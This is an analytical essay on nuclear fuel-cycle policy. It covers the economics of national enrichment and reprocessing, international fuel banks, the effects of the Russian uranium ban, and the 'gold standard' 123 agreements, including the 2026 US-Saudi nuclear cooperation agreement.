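In 2007 the Brazilian physicist José Goldemberg defended Brazil's practice of importing its fuel from Urenco and keeping its own plant as a reserve. He wrote that this satisfied national pride and guaranteed supply "at small expense". He was right about the expense. At 114,000 SWU a year, the Resende plant would cost about $100 per SWU more than a large plant, or $11 million a year in 2006 dollars. Even after inflation, that is less than 2 percent of what Brazil's nuclear electricity would earn at $70 per megawatt-hour. A national plant is a poor investment, but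 a government that wants one for another reason can easily afford it.

### Reprocessing costs more than it saves

Reprocessing has a much weaker commercial case. A tonne of used fuel from the example reactor contains about 11.5 kg of plutonium, enough for about 145 kg of MOX fuel at 8 percent plutonium. Making the same amount of ordinary fuel would take about $400,000 worth of natural uranium, at $152 per kilogram, and enrichment, at $200 per SWU. The plutonium therefore saves at most $400 per kilogram of used fuel reprocessed, before subtracting the extra cost of making MOX, which is harder to handle than uranium fuel. The recovered uranium adds a little to the savings.

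In 2003 Matthew Bunn, Steve Fetter, John Holdren and Bob van der Zwaan calculated how expensive natural uranium would have to become before recycling used fuel cost no more than storing and burying it. Assuming that reprocessing cost $1,000 per kilogram, or roughly $1,800 in today's money, they arrived at about $360 per kilogram of uranium, nine times the price at the time. After inflation that is around $640, more than four times what American reactor owners paid in 2025.

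Later experience in Japan and Britain supports the same conclusion. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission estimated in 2011 that a fuel cycle with reprocessing would cost about 2 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1 yen for direct disposal. Britain closed its newer reprocessing plant at Sellafield in 2018, after foreign customers stopped placing orders, and its older one in 2022. In 2025 the British government decided to immobilise and bury its civil plutonium, so it now treats the product of decades of reprocessing as waste.

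France is the main exception among Western countries. In 2024 its government said it would keep the La Hague plants running beyond 2040 and prepare replacements. France built La Hague decades ago, partly with foreign customers' money, so continuing costs it much less than starting would cost a newcomer. The replacements will be a harder test, because France will have to pay for them itself.

Supporters of reprocessing say that comparing fuel costs misses two benefits, one of which is less waste. Removing the uranium, which makes up about 95 percent of used fuel, greatly reduces the volume of the most radioactive waste. But the size of an underground repository depends largely on how much heat the waste gives off, and used MOX fuel is hotter than ordinary used fuel. A country that recycles its plutonium once and then buries the used MOX therefore saves much less space than the reduction in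 volume suggests.

The other benefit is long-run supply. Fast reactors, of which Russia runs two, could get dozens of times more energy from each tonne of natural uranium by turning uranium-238 into plutonium and burning it, but this requires reprocessing. Long-run supply is the best argument for reprocessing, and it would become a strong one if uranium grew scarce. However, Bunn and his colleagues found that even if fast reactors cost only slightly more to build than ordinary ones, uranium would have to reach about $340 per kilogram in 2003 dollars before they broke even. A country that declines to reprocess now can also do so later, because used fuel in storage keeps nearly all its plutonium for centuries and becomes easier to handle as it cools.

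### How many countries buy

The U.S. Geological Survey, using IAEA data, counts 416 power reactors in 31 countries. Only eight of those countries enrich uranium commercially: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil. Germany has a large Urenco plant but shut its last reactors in 2023.

That leaves 23 countries. The WISE Uranium Project lists small enrichment plants in Argentina, India and Iran, and Pakistan has centrifuges that it built for weapons. The other 19 have no enrichment plant. Canada and Romania do not need one because their reactors run on natural uranium, but the remaining 17 depend on foreign suppliers. Of those, only South Korea and Ukraine have more than ten reactors, so they are the most likely to lose money by not enriching uranium themselves.

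A country with its own enrichment plant can still depend on foreign suppliers. American reactor owners bought 77 percent of their enrichment from abroad in 2025, including 26 percent from Russia.

Reprocessing is rarer. Of the 31 countries, only France and Russia do it on a large commercial scale. India reprocesses fuel for its own fast-reactor programme, China has a small plant, and Japan is still trying to finish its plant at Rokkasho.

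### Reasons that have little to do with price

Short and colleagues concluded that national and economic security mattered more than cost in both Brazil and Argentina. Each country began its enrichment programme after suppliers responded to India's 1974 test by restricting nuclear exports, which gave both a reason to develop the technology themselves. Argentina closed its only uranium mine in the 1990s because imports were much cheaper, yet it planned to restart an outdated gaseous diffusion plant. It said it wanted to preserve its right to enrich. Its concern was reasonable, because President Bush had recently proposed barring every country without a working plant from enrichment.

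Brazil also wants nuclear submarines. Its agreements with suppliers bar it from importing fuel for them, so, according to Short and colleagues, it would have to enrich the uranium itself whatever the cost. Other governments mainly fear that a supplier might stop selling them fuel.

Jobs are a weaker reason to enrich uranium at home than politicians may suggest. Urenco employs a little over 2,700 people to run plants with a capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year, more than a quarter of the world total. By Short and colleagues' figures, the wage bill at Resende would be about $4 million a year. Exporting is not especially lucrative either. Urenco's net income in 2025 was €249 million, and a newcomer would have to win customers from Urenco.

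Bargaining power can be worth far more. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment in exchange for relief from international sanctions. Without an enrichment program, it would have had much less to offer.

The same plants also bring a government closer to being able to build a bomb. Economies of scale make a small plant a bad source of reactor fuel, but they hardly matter for weapons. At 114,000 SWU a year, Resende would be too small to supply Brazil's two reactors but could make nearly twenty significant quantities a year. Even at $1,000 per SWU, five times the spot price, enriching one significant quantity would cost $5.8 million, a trivial sum for a weapons programme.

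Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that buying enriched uranium is cheaper for most states than producing it and does not arouse the same suspicion of ulterior motives. That suspicion is understandable, but a plant's poor economics cannot confirm that a state wants a weapon. Brazil's enrichment plant makes little more commercial sense than Iran's did, and inspectors have found no sign that Brazil is using it for a bomb.

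## Did guaranteed fuel supplies persuade countries not to make their own?

Some governments say they need their own enrichment plants in case a foreign supplier cuts off their fuel for political reasons. Since the mid-2000s, suppliers and the IAEA have tried to remove that fear by guaranteeing fuel and setting aside reserves of low-enriched uranium. The guarantees may have reassured a few buyers, but there is no clear case of a country dropping a plan to enrich because of them, and apparently no country has ever drawn on a reserve.

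### When suppliers stopped supplying

In 1963 the United States agreed to sell India enriched uranium for thirty years for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India promised to use no other fuel in them. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which, after a grace period, ended such exports to countries like India that refused inspection of all their nuclear plants. President Carter approved a further sale in 1980 over the objections of the House of Representatives, and the Senate let it stand by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

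The Tarapur reactors kept running after India lost a supplier, and China and Russia later sold India fuel for them as well. But India had learned that a new law in the seller's country could override a thirty-year contract.

Iran tells a similar story about France. In the mid-1970s the shah's government lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion and took an indirect 10 percent share in Eurodif, a company building a large enrichment plant in southern France. The share entitled Iran to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled most of the shah's nuclear programme and stopped paying. When it later asked for the uranium, France refused. A settlement in 1991 returned Iran's money with interest, but Iran never received any fuel. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that foreign suppliers cannot be trusted. It is weaker evidence than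 they suggest, because Iran stopped paying before France refused to deliver, and it had no working reactor to use the fuel.

Besides political risk, buyers faced the risk that suppliers would run out of enrichment capacity. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts because its plants were fully booked, and it made some existing contracts conditional. Brazil was among the customers affected, and a year later it signed its deal with West Germany.

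### Proposals from the suppliers

In June 2004, four months after President Bush proposed that no more countries be allowed to buy enrichment plants, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked an international group of experts for alternatives. The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), set out five, starting with the easiest. Suppliers could offer long-term contracts with government backing. The IAEA could guarantee supplies, perhaps by running a fuel bank. Countries could voluntarily turn their national plants into shared ones, or they could build new plants together. If nuclear power expanded greatly, whole regions might eventually share a fuel cycle.

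The experts had two working examples of shared enrichment, Urenco and Eurodif. Urenco's partners owned the technology jointly. At Eurodif, only France enriched uranium, while the other partners invested in the plant and received enriched uranium. The experts preferred Eurodif's arrangement on proliferation grounds, because a partner that never handles the machines cannot copy them. The drawback for the partner, as Iran's experience shows, is that another government controls the plant holding its uranium.

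Many more proposals followed. A table by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, lists at least eleven by mid-2007. One, from June 2006, came from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States, all of which already had enrichment plants.

The most ambitious fuel supply plan was the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which the Bush administration announced in February 2006. Supplier countries would lease fuel to others and take it back after use, and the customers would refrain from enriching and reprocessing. To deal with the returned fuel, the United States would restart reprocessing and build fast reactors to burn the plutonium and other long-lived elements. Congress doubted that the technology was ready and gave the work less than half of the $395 million the administration wanted for 2008. Abroad, the plan looked like another attempt to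 divide the world into sellers and buyers. By September 2007, its statement of principles assured members that they would not give up any rights, which removed the main condition, that customers refrain from enriching and reprocessing. President Obama's administration cancelled the American part in 2009, and the rest became a discussion forum with a different name.

### Three reserves

Three physical stocks of LEU date from this period. The last column shows how many years each would supply the 1-gigawatt reactor in the earlier example, which uses 20 tonnes a year.

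| Reserve | Created | LEU | Who paid | When a buyer may ask | Years of fuel for one reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angarsk, Russia | 2010 | 120 tonnes | Russia | Suppliers refuse for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial | 6 |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | 2011 | about 230 tonnes | United States | Supplies fail and the market offers no alternative | 11 to 12 |
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 2019 | 90 tonnes | Donors | Supplies fail in exceptional circumstances and the buyer has no other source | 4 to 5 |

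Together they hold about 440 tonnes. A country with ten large reactors would use all of it in a little over two years.

One of Russia's two arrangements at Angarsk, in Siberia, is a shared enrichment company, which Russia and Kazakhstan founded in May 2007 and which Ukraine and Armenia later joined. According to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*, members get assured access to enrichment without receiving the technology, and they remain free to develop their own. Although Ukraine was a part-owner, it stopped buying Russian fuel altogether after the 2022 invasion.

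Any IAEA member in good standing can buy from the reserve if suppliers have turned it away for political reasons, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* (2010). The IAEA valued the reserve at roughly $250 million when it signed the agreement with Russia that year. Russia pays for storage, security and safeguards. A buyer would pay the spot price, and Russia would use the money to replenish the stock.

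The American reserve was made from weapons material. According to NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration Amended Record of Decision* (2011), the agency was diluting 17.4 tonnes of surplus HEU into about 290 tonnes of LEU, of which it would keep about 230. The U.S. Department of Energy (2011) offered the reserve to American reactor owners and to foreign ones that bought through an American company. Foreign purchases made this way are still subject to American export law, including the Act that ended the Tarapur sales, so the reserve gives foreign buyers little protection against a political decision in Washington.

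### What a country must show to use the IAEA's bank

The IAEA's bank was meant to avoid this problem, because the agency itself owns the uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American group, started it in 2006 by offering $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments added $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed. The $150 million total covered setting up the bank and running it for ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*.

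According to the Arms Control Association (2015), the IAEA wanted uranium that it could release without asking the country that had produced it. It also needed to store the uranium in a country that was not a major enrichment supplier. Kazakhstan, which mines more uranium than any other country but does not enrich it, offered space at its Ulba metal plant. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA had to negotiate transit rights with Russia and China.

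A government that wants fuel from the bank applies to the IAEA's director general, who decides whether it meets five conditions that the IAEA has published:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
2. The country cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means.
3. The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material in the country.
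4. The IAEA's board is not considering any safeguards problem there.
5. The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will cover the uranium it receives.

The country then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. At $152 per kilogram of natural uranium and $200 per SWU, a year's supply for the example reactor would cost about $56 million. After payment, the Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and sends them by train towards a factory that can make the uranium into fuel. The country may use the uranium only in a power reactor, and needs the IAEA's permission to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.

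Leaving the decision to the director general makes it harder for a hostile government on the board to block a sale. But the fourth condition still gives the board some influence, because an open question about safeguards disqualifies a country even before the board has reached a conclusion.

The bank would not have helped India or Iran, the two countries whose complaints did most to make the case for guarantees. India had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so it would have failed the fifth condition after 1980. Iran had no reactor in operation until 2011, and the board has been considering its safeguards record for most of the time since 2003. The conditions are sensible, because a bank that supplied countries under suspicion would undermine the inspectors. But they limit the bank to the rare case in which a country with a clean record loses all its suppliers through no fault of its own.

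The bank also stores enriched uranium hexafluoride rather than finished fuel. The experts in 2005 considered hexafluoride the most flexible form because it keeps well and can go to any fabrication plant. Finished fuel assemblies would be more useful in an emergency, but manufacturers tailor them to a particular reactor and even to the history of its core. The bank would therefore not help a country that had lost its only fuel fabricator.

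The bank opened in December 2019. According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the Ulba plant has reported no requests since then. There is also no public record of foreign buyers withdrawing fuel from the Russian or American reserves. The reserves are a form of insurance, so they could have been useful even if nobody drew on them. A better test is whether they changed what countries decided to build.

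### Why so few governments changed their plans

Many developing countries saw the guarantees as the inducement in Bush's proposal to bar newcomers from enrichment. The experts of 2005 had themselves suggested that a country accepting a guarantee would give up enrichment and reprocessing at least for the length of the contract. They also acknowledged that many countries opposed new restrictions on civilian technology while the nuclear-weapon states made so little progress on disarmament, and that some would resent leaving the profits to a few suppliers.

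Location was another difficulty. A "virtual" bank, made up of promises from existing suppliers, would have been cheap and easy to organise, but the experts pointed out that its uranium would have been in the countries that anxious buyers trusted least.

The suspicion divided the IAEA's board, which normally works by consensus. In November 2009 the board approved the Russian reserve by 23 votes to 8, with Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa among those against. A year later it approved the agency's own fuel bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. By then the bank's supporters had made clear that using it would not affect any country's right to develop its own fuel cycle, and the IAEA still says this.

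That concession made the bank acceptable, but it also let countries enrich uranium and remain eligible. The bank could dissuade a country from building its own enrichment plant only by making the plant seem unnecessary, and the market had already done that for most buyers. The experts described a Finnish power plant that had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies in only two years. World enrichment capacity exceeded demand. The experts observed that if a fuel bank could have made the business more profitable, the industry would already have set one up.

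Reactor owners can also keep their own reserve. At the end of 2025, American owners held uranium equivalent to 118 million pounds of uranium oxide, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, nearly three times the amount in the fuel they loaded that year. For the example reactor, an extra year's supply of enriched uranium costs about $56 million. Financing it at 7 percent interest would cost about $4 million a year, less than 1 percent of the reactor's income. The owner could use this reserve at once, without applying to anyone. It is also cheaper than an enrichment plant built for one reactor, which by the earlier estimates would cost $8 million a year more than buying, even at the high spot price of 2026.

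The governments that wanted their own plants mostly had reasons that a fuel bank could not address. Brazil wanted submarine fuel and technological independence. Saudi Arabia's energy minister said in 2023 that the kingdom planned to produce nuclear fuel for export as well as for itself, according to the Arms Control Association, and guaranteed imports would not help it become an exporter.

The United Arab Emirates is the most likely success. It contributed $10 million to the IAEA's fuel bank, gave up enrichment and buys its fuel from several companies. But it decided to give up enrichment by 2009, ten years before the bank held any uranium, and did so mainly to secure American cooperation. At most, the prospect of guaranteed supplies made that decision easier.

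### Russia's offer of a complete service

Russia's state company Rosatom has had more influence on how new nuclear countries get their fuel, through its reactor sales. The Arms Control Association notes that Rosatom prefers contracts that include fuel for the life of the reactor, because they are profitable. At El Dabaa in Egypt, Russia is lending up to $25 billion for four reactors and has agreed to supply their fuel. At Akkuyu in Turkey, Rosatom finances and owns the plant. For Rooppur in Bangladesh, Russia also agreed to take back the used fuel.

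Under this arrangement, a country buying its first reactor gets finished fuel assemblies for that reactor, a loan and, in some contracts, a way to get rid of its most dangerous waste. The fuel banks provide none of these. Taking back used fuel also helps prevent proliferation, because the plutonium leaves the country with it. A company that expects to sell fuel for sixty years also has little reason to help its customer build an enrichment plant.

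It is hard to say how much enrichment this has prevented, since Egypt, Turkey and Bangladesh might not have built enrichment plants anyway. A fuel contract also doesn't stop a government that is determined to enrich. Iran accepted Russian fuel for Bushehr while building enrichment plants of its own. The arrangement leaves the other three countries dependent on one supplier for fuel, spare parts and often credit. After 2022, even countries that had bought Russian fuel for decades began to see such dependence as a more serious problem.

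### Does the break with Russia strengthen the case for national plants?

Russia still has about 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, according to an estimate in *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In May 2024 President Biden signed a ban on importing Russian low-enriched uranium, which took effect that August and runs until the end of 2040. The energy secretary can grant waivers until 1 January 2028 if no other source is available or the national interest requires it, according to GAO and the World Nuclear Association's *US Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting its uranium exports to the United States.

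So far the waivers have mattered more than the ban. Russia supplied about 20 percent of the enrichment that American reactor owners bought in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025, the first full year of the ban. The investment firm Sprott calculated that Russian enrichment sales to EU utilities rose 12 percent in 2025, according to The Northern Miner's *Europe’s Russian uranium reliance grows, Sprott says*. Digges (2026) writes in *Urenco expands, Europe moves unevenly away from Rosatom* that operators of Soviet-designed reactors cannot quickly end decades of technological dependence.

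The fuel reserves are far too small for a supply interruption of this size. The ban covers about 400 tonnes of Russian LEU a year, nearly as much as all three reserves hold. The American reserve, which domestic companies may use, would replace those deliveries for about seven months.

New plants will take longer. In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded Orano $900 million towards an enrichment plant in Tennessee that could start operating in the 2030s. The department had earlier hoped to support enough production to replace about a quarter of the Russian imports, and it expects companies to pay for the rest. Urenco is expanding its plants in New Mexico and the Netherlands. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study cited by GAO found that American plants were unlikely to be able to fill the gap by 2028. GAO also criticised the department for spending so much without a documented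 analysis of whether its awards were large enough.

HALEU, which many small reactor designs need, is much scarcer. Only Russia and China can make it on a large scale. The American company Centrus had made 900 kg by June 2025, using sixteen centrifuges, and was on course to make another 900 kg within a year. The Energy Department expects to have about 21 tonnes for reactor developers by the end of 2028, mostly by diluting HEU, but doubts that this will be enough. TerraPower, one of those developers, has turned to a company in South Africa. Enrichment companies hesitate to build plants before anyone has ordered the reactors, while customers are reluctant to order reactors that may have no fuel. In January 2026 the department awarded Centrus and another company, General Matter, $900 million each to break the deadlock. None of the three reserves stocks HALEU, so a country that buys a reactor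 that needs it has no international backup.

All this is a good argument for more enrichment in the United States, which has 96 large reactors that need about 15 million SWU a year and already has nuclear weapons. South Korea, with more than twenty reactors, also has a reasonable commercial case for enrichment. President Trump dropped American opposition to South Korean enrichment in November 2025, and the two governments are negotiating its scope.

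Most other countries would gain more from larger stocks and contracts with several suppliers than from their own enrichment plants. A national plant started today would probably open after the Western expansions, and its owner might still depend on foreigners for natural uranium, conversion and finished fuel. The HALEU shortage is a stronger argument for a national plant, because there is so little HALEU to stockpile or buy. But a plant that makes HALEU is also much closer to producing weapons-grade uranium than one that stops at 5 percent enrichment. A country worried about HALEU supply can more safely choose a reactor that runs on ordinary LEU.

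## What is the gold standard, and does it survive the Saudi agreement?

Before American companies can sell a reactor or its fuel to another country, US law requires the two governments to have a 123 agreement. In a "gold standard" agreement, the partner gives up enrichment and reprocessing and adopts the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Of the 26 agreements that Menton counts, only those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan meet this standard. The agreement with Saudi Arabia, still before Congress in early December 2026, does not. Like most of the others, it doesn't rule out enrichment, but unusually, it lays out a route to it. It also drops the Additional Protocol, which nearly every other American partner has accepted.

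### What the law requires

The Atomic Energy Act sets nine conditions for a 123 agreement, which the Arms Control Association lists. In plain terms:

1. IAEA safeguards cover everything the United States supplies, for as long as the partner has it.
2. A partner without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material.
3. The partner does not use American supplies for weapons or any other military purpose.
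4. The United States can demand its supplies back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement.
5. The partner needs American consent to pass supplies on.
6. It guards the material properly.
7. It needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material.
8. It needs American approval for any plutonium or HEU that comes out of the cooperation.
9. The same conditions apply to whatever the partner makes or builds with American help.

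None of these conditions requires a partner to give up enrichment or reprocessing. The seventh gives the United States a veto, but only over American material and material produced with American equipment. A country that mined its own uranium and built its own centrifuges could enrich without American consent. The gold standard's main addition to the law is that the Emirates' promise covers their whole territory, wherever the uranium and machines come from.

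An ordinary 123 agreement can take effect without a vote in Congress. The foreign affairs committees of the two chambers have 30 days to review it, and the full Congress has another 60, not counting long adjournments. The agreement then takes effect unless both chambers have passed a resolution of disapproval. The president can veto that resolution, and opponents need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. Congress has to vote in favour of an agreement only if the president waives one of the nine conditions.

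A defence law for 2020 requires the president to send Congress a report justifying any nuclear cooperation agreement with a country that lacks the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration sent one for Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

### What the Emirates gave up, and what they got

The Emirates had good reason to reassure Washington, because traders in Dubai had handled shipments for Khan's smuggling network and Iran, across the Gulf, was expanding its enrichment programme. In April 2008 the Emirati government announced that it would not enrich or reprocess at home. The 123 agreement made the promise binding when it took effect on 17 December 2009.

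Ten days later a group led by the South Korean power company KEPCO won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. American firms lost the main contract but got some work as subcontractors. KEPCO also needed American permission because its reactor was based on an American design. The fourth reactor began commercial operation in September 2024, and the plant now supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity.

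The Emirates' agreement also lets them ask for the details, and for talks on amending their own terms, if the United States gives more favourable terms to another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. It does not oblige the United States to agree to a change.

In 2010 a State Department spokesman called the Emirati agreement the gold standard, and the name stuck.

### Why so few countries followed

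Taiwan accepted the same terms in an agreement that took effect in 2014. It gave up little, because it had already promised in the 1970s not to reprocess and still depended on the United States for protection.

Jordan has uranium deposits and wanted to keep the option of enriching. Its officials also objected to conditions that went beyond the NPT and applied to one country or region at a time. Jordan and the United States never concluded an agreement. Jordan chose a Russian supplier in 2013, then dropped the project in 2018 over financing.

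Vietnam had already arranged to buy reactors from Russia and Japan, so it could refuse to commit to giving up enrichment and reprocessing. In its 2014 agreement with the United States, it stated only a non-binding intention to buy fuel on the market. Jordan and Vietnam had both accepted the Additional Protocol, so their only dispute with the United States was over that commitment. By 2012 the Obama administration had told Congress that it would decide case by case whether to ask for it.

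South Korea wanted the same advance consent to reprocess that Japan has, partly because it was running out of room for used fuel at its reactor sites. Its 2015 agreement gave it less than that, allowing it to do the early stages of research on pyroprocessing, a kind of reprocessing that leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements. It can also seek American consent, through a joint commission, to enrich American-supplied uranium to below 20 percent.

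India's exception was far larger. In 2006 Congress let the president exempt India from the rule that partners without recognised nuclear-weapon status must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) made a matching exception in September 2008, and Congress approved the US-India agreement that autumn. India put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and kept the rest uninspected, for any use. It could import uranium for the inspected reactors, which left more of its own for weapons. In 2010 the United States also agreed to let India reprocess American-supplied fuel in new plants under safeguards.

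The Bush administration argued that the agreement with India would bring American companies reactor orders. By September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, none had sold India a reactor. Meanwhile, China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan. The NSG had made no exception for Pakistan, but China claimed that an older contract covered the reactors.

| Partner | In force | Enrichment and reprocessing | Additional Protocol |
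|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2008 | Advance consent to reprocess in safeguarded plants (2010) | A limited version, adopted later |
| UAE | 2009 | Binding promise to do neither | Yes |
| Taiwan | 2014 | Binding promise to do neither | Yes |
| Vietnam | 2014 | Non-binding intention to buy fuel | Yes |
| South Korea | 2015 | Consent needed, with an agreed way to seek it | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Pending | Consent to enrich possible after a two-year study | No |

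### What the Saudi agreement allows

American and Saudi officials negotiated on and off for more than a decade, mainly because Saudi Arabia would not accept either half of the gold standard. The agreement that Marco Rubio helped send to Congress as secretary of state includes neither, although as a senator he had written a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required both. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it two days later. On 24 August the administration sent it to Congress, where it became House Document 119-191.

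Most of the agreement is conventional. It runs for 30 years, forbids military use and requires American consent for reprocessing. Unusually, it also lets Saudi Arabia enrich uranium covered by the agreement, but only if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study. The study also covers conversion, the step before enrichment, and is meant to examine the economics, the proliferation risk and the IAEA's ability to inspect the technology.

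The study begins when the agreement takes effect. If that happens in December 2026, the study should end around December 2028, a few weeks before President Trump's term ends, so his successor might well make the decision. Even a favourable study would not allow the United States to hand over a plant, because the law requires a separate agreement to transfer enrichment technology, as Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy points out.

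Any Saudi enrichment would be limited to 5 percent uranium-235 unless a further study led both governments to raise the limit, to at most 20 percent. Richard Nephew, who worked on the American negotiations with Iran, thinks the 5 percent limit would keep Saudi Arabia a reasonable distance from bomb material (Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*). But enriching uranium to 5 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 20 percent takes nearly all of it. The 2015 deal held Iran to a lower limit than either. The Saudi limit would give inspectors a clear threshold to monitor, but whether Saudi Arabia has an enrichment plant at all matters much more.

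The agreement neither authorizes enrichment nor rules it out, but the administration has described these provisions confusingly. Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material!" Wright was closer to the text when he said there was no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term, because the country did not yet have a reactor.

Two side letters remain classified. According to press reports, one deals with the preference for American suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study recommends against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another supplier after ten years. That term, if it exists, would greatly weaken the American veto. Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat who read the classified material, complained that it included a blank page marked "to be filled in later" (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, *Congressman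 Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal*, 2026).

### Inspectors at some sites but not others

Saudi Arabia already has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Until 2024, an exemption for countries with very little nuclear material suspended most of the usual safeguards procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. In place of the Additional Protocol, the United States negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out.

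The bilateral agreement adds a good deal to ordinary safeguards at "covered sites", where Saudi Arabia does nuclear work under the 123 agreement. Inspectors could enter on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, and take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia would have to describe each building, report its nuclear imports from the United States and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle.

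Elsewhere it adds very little. The Arms Control Association finds that it gives no right to visit undeclared sites. Much the same gap let Iraq hide its weapons programme. The extra inspections also would not cover a uranium mine or centrifuge workshop that Saudi Arabia ran alone. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the two governments promise only to consult the IAEA about how to resolve it.

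Wright defended the omission by claiming that only two American partners had adopted the protocol. Menton points out that only two, Argentina and Brazil, have not. *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) counts 51 partner countries with the protocol in force. The number is that high because one agreement can cover many countries, as the one with Euratom does. The report comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank that seldom agrees with arms control groups.

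The omission also fits poorly with the NSG's 2011 criteria for selling enrichment technology. The administration could argue that the bilateral agreement, once the IAEA's board approves it, is an acceptable substitute for the protocol, but members allowed substitutes with Brazil and Argentina in mind. The administration's public assessment of the proliferation risks does not address the question.

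### A plant that its host could not look inside

Press reports describe a possible enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia that American companies would run as a sealed "black box" (Atlantic Council's *Experts react*). The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

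FDD objects that the public agreement contains no black-box terms. Nephew answers that the agreement has the same effect because it forbids the transfer of restricted data, a legal category that includes secret information about enriching uranium. He is probably right that this protects the designs, but it does not settle who would guard and staff the plant or what would happen to it in a crisis.

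Information could leak even if everyone tried to obey the rules. Saudi officials would take part in the joint study, the Saudi safety regulator would need to know something about the plant, and Saudi Arabia would have to describe it to the IAEA. A future Saudi government could also seize the plant, a risk that exists even if Saudi engineers learn nothing about centrifuge design. A plant big enough to fuel the two 1.4-gigawatt reactors that Saudi Arabia plans would need a capacity of about 380,000 SWU a year. If the new operators could keep the machines running without the Americans, and already had reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, they could do the enrichment work for one significant quantity in less than two days at full capacity. They would first need time to rearrange the plant, and the United States might build in ways to disable it.

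The plant would also be a target. The United States and Israel have bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Menton notes that Iran might retaliate by attacking a new one across the Gulf.

It is unclear whose centrifuges a Saudi enrichment plant would use. The large commercial plant in the United States uses Urenco's, which Washington cannot transfer on its own. Centrus has an American design but has used it only on a small scale. A Saudi plant would also compete for engineers and suppliers with the expansion of enrichment in the United States.

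The commercial case for the plant is weak but not absurd. By the earlier estimates, enrichment at a plant of this size would cost around $200 per SWU, about the spot price in mid-2026. That assumes Saudi Arabia builds both reactors. Until it does, the plant would have no domestic customers.

### The arguments in Congress

Opponents cite Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". Two foreign ministers have since made similar remarks. The administration's assessment calls the crown prince's statements concerning, but weighs them against the kingdom's repeated commitments to peaceful use. The Arms Control Association replies that Washington has no reason to believe the promises more than the threats, especially when Saudi Arabia refuses the inspections that would make the promises credible. It also thinks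 Iran is less likely to accept the Additional Protocol and limits on enrichment if Saudi Arabia has accepted neither.

Markey and his fellow Democrat Jeff Merkley, who lead the opposition in the Senate, call the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" in the Middle East (Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). Markey also says Saudi Arabia doesn't need nuclear power, because it has oil, gas, sun and wind. This is their weakest argument, because the Emirates have the same resources and get a quarter of their electricity from Barakah, and Saudi power stations burn oil that the country could otherwise export.

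The administration presents the agreement mainly as a business deal. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a multi-billion-dollar partnership, American jobs and high non-proliferation standards. Saudi Arabia agrees to work on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle with "qualified suppliers", which are mostly American, though the two governments can add others. The Arms Control Association doubts that orders for American reactors will follow, because they tend to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. It cites reports that a side letter lets Saudi Arabia use foreign companies if they offer better terms. The disappointing results in India support its doubts.

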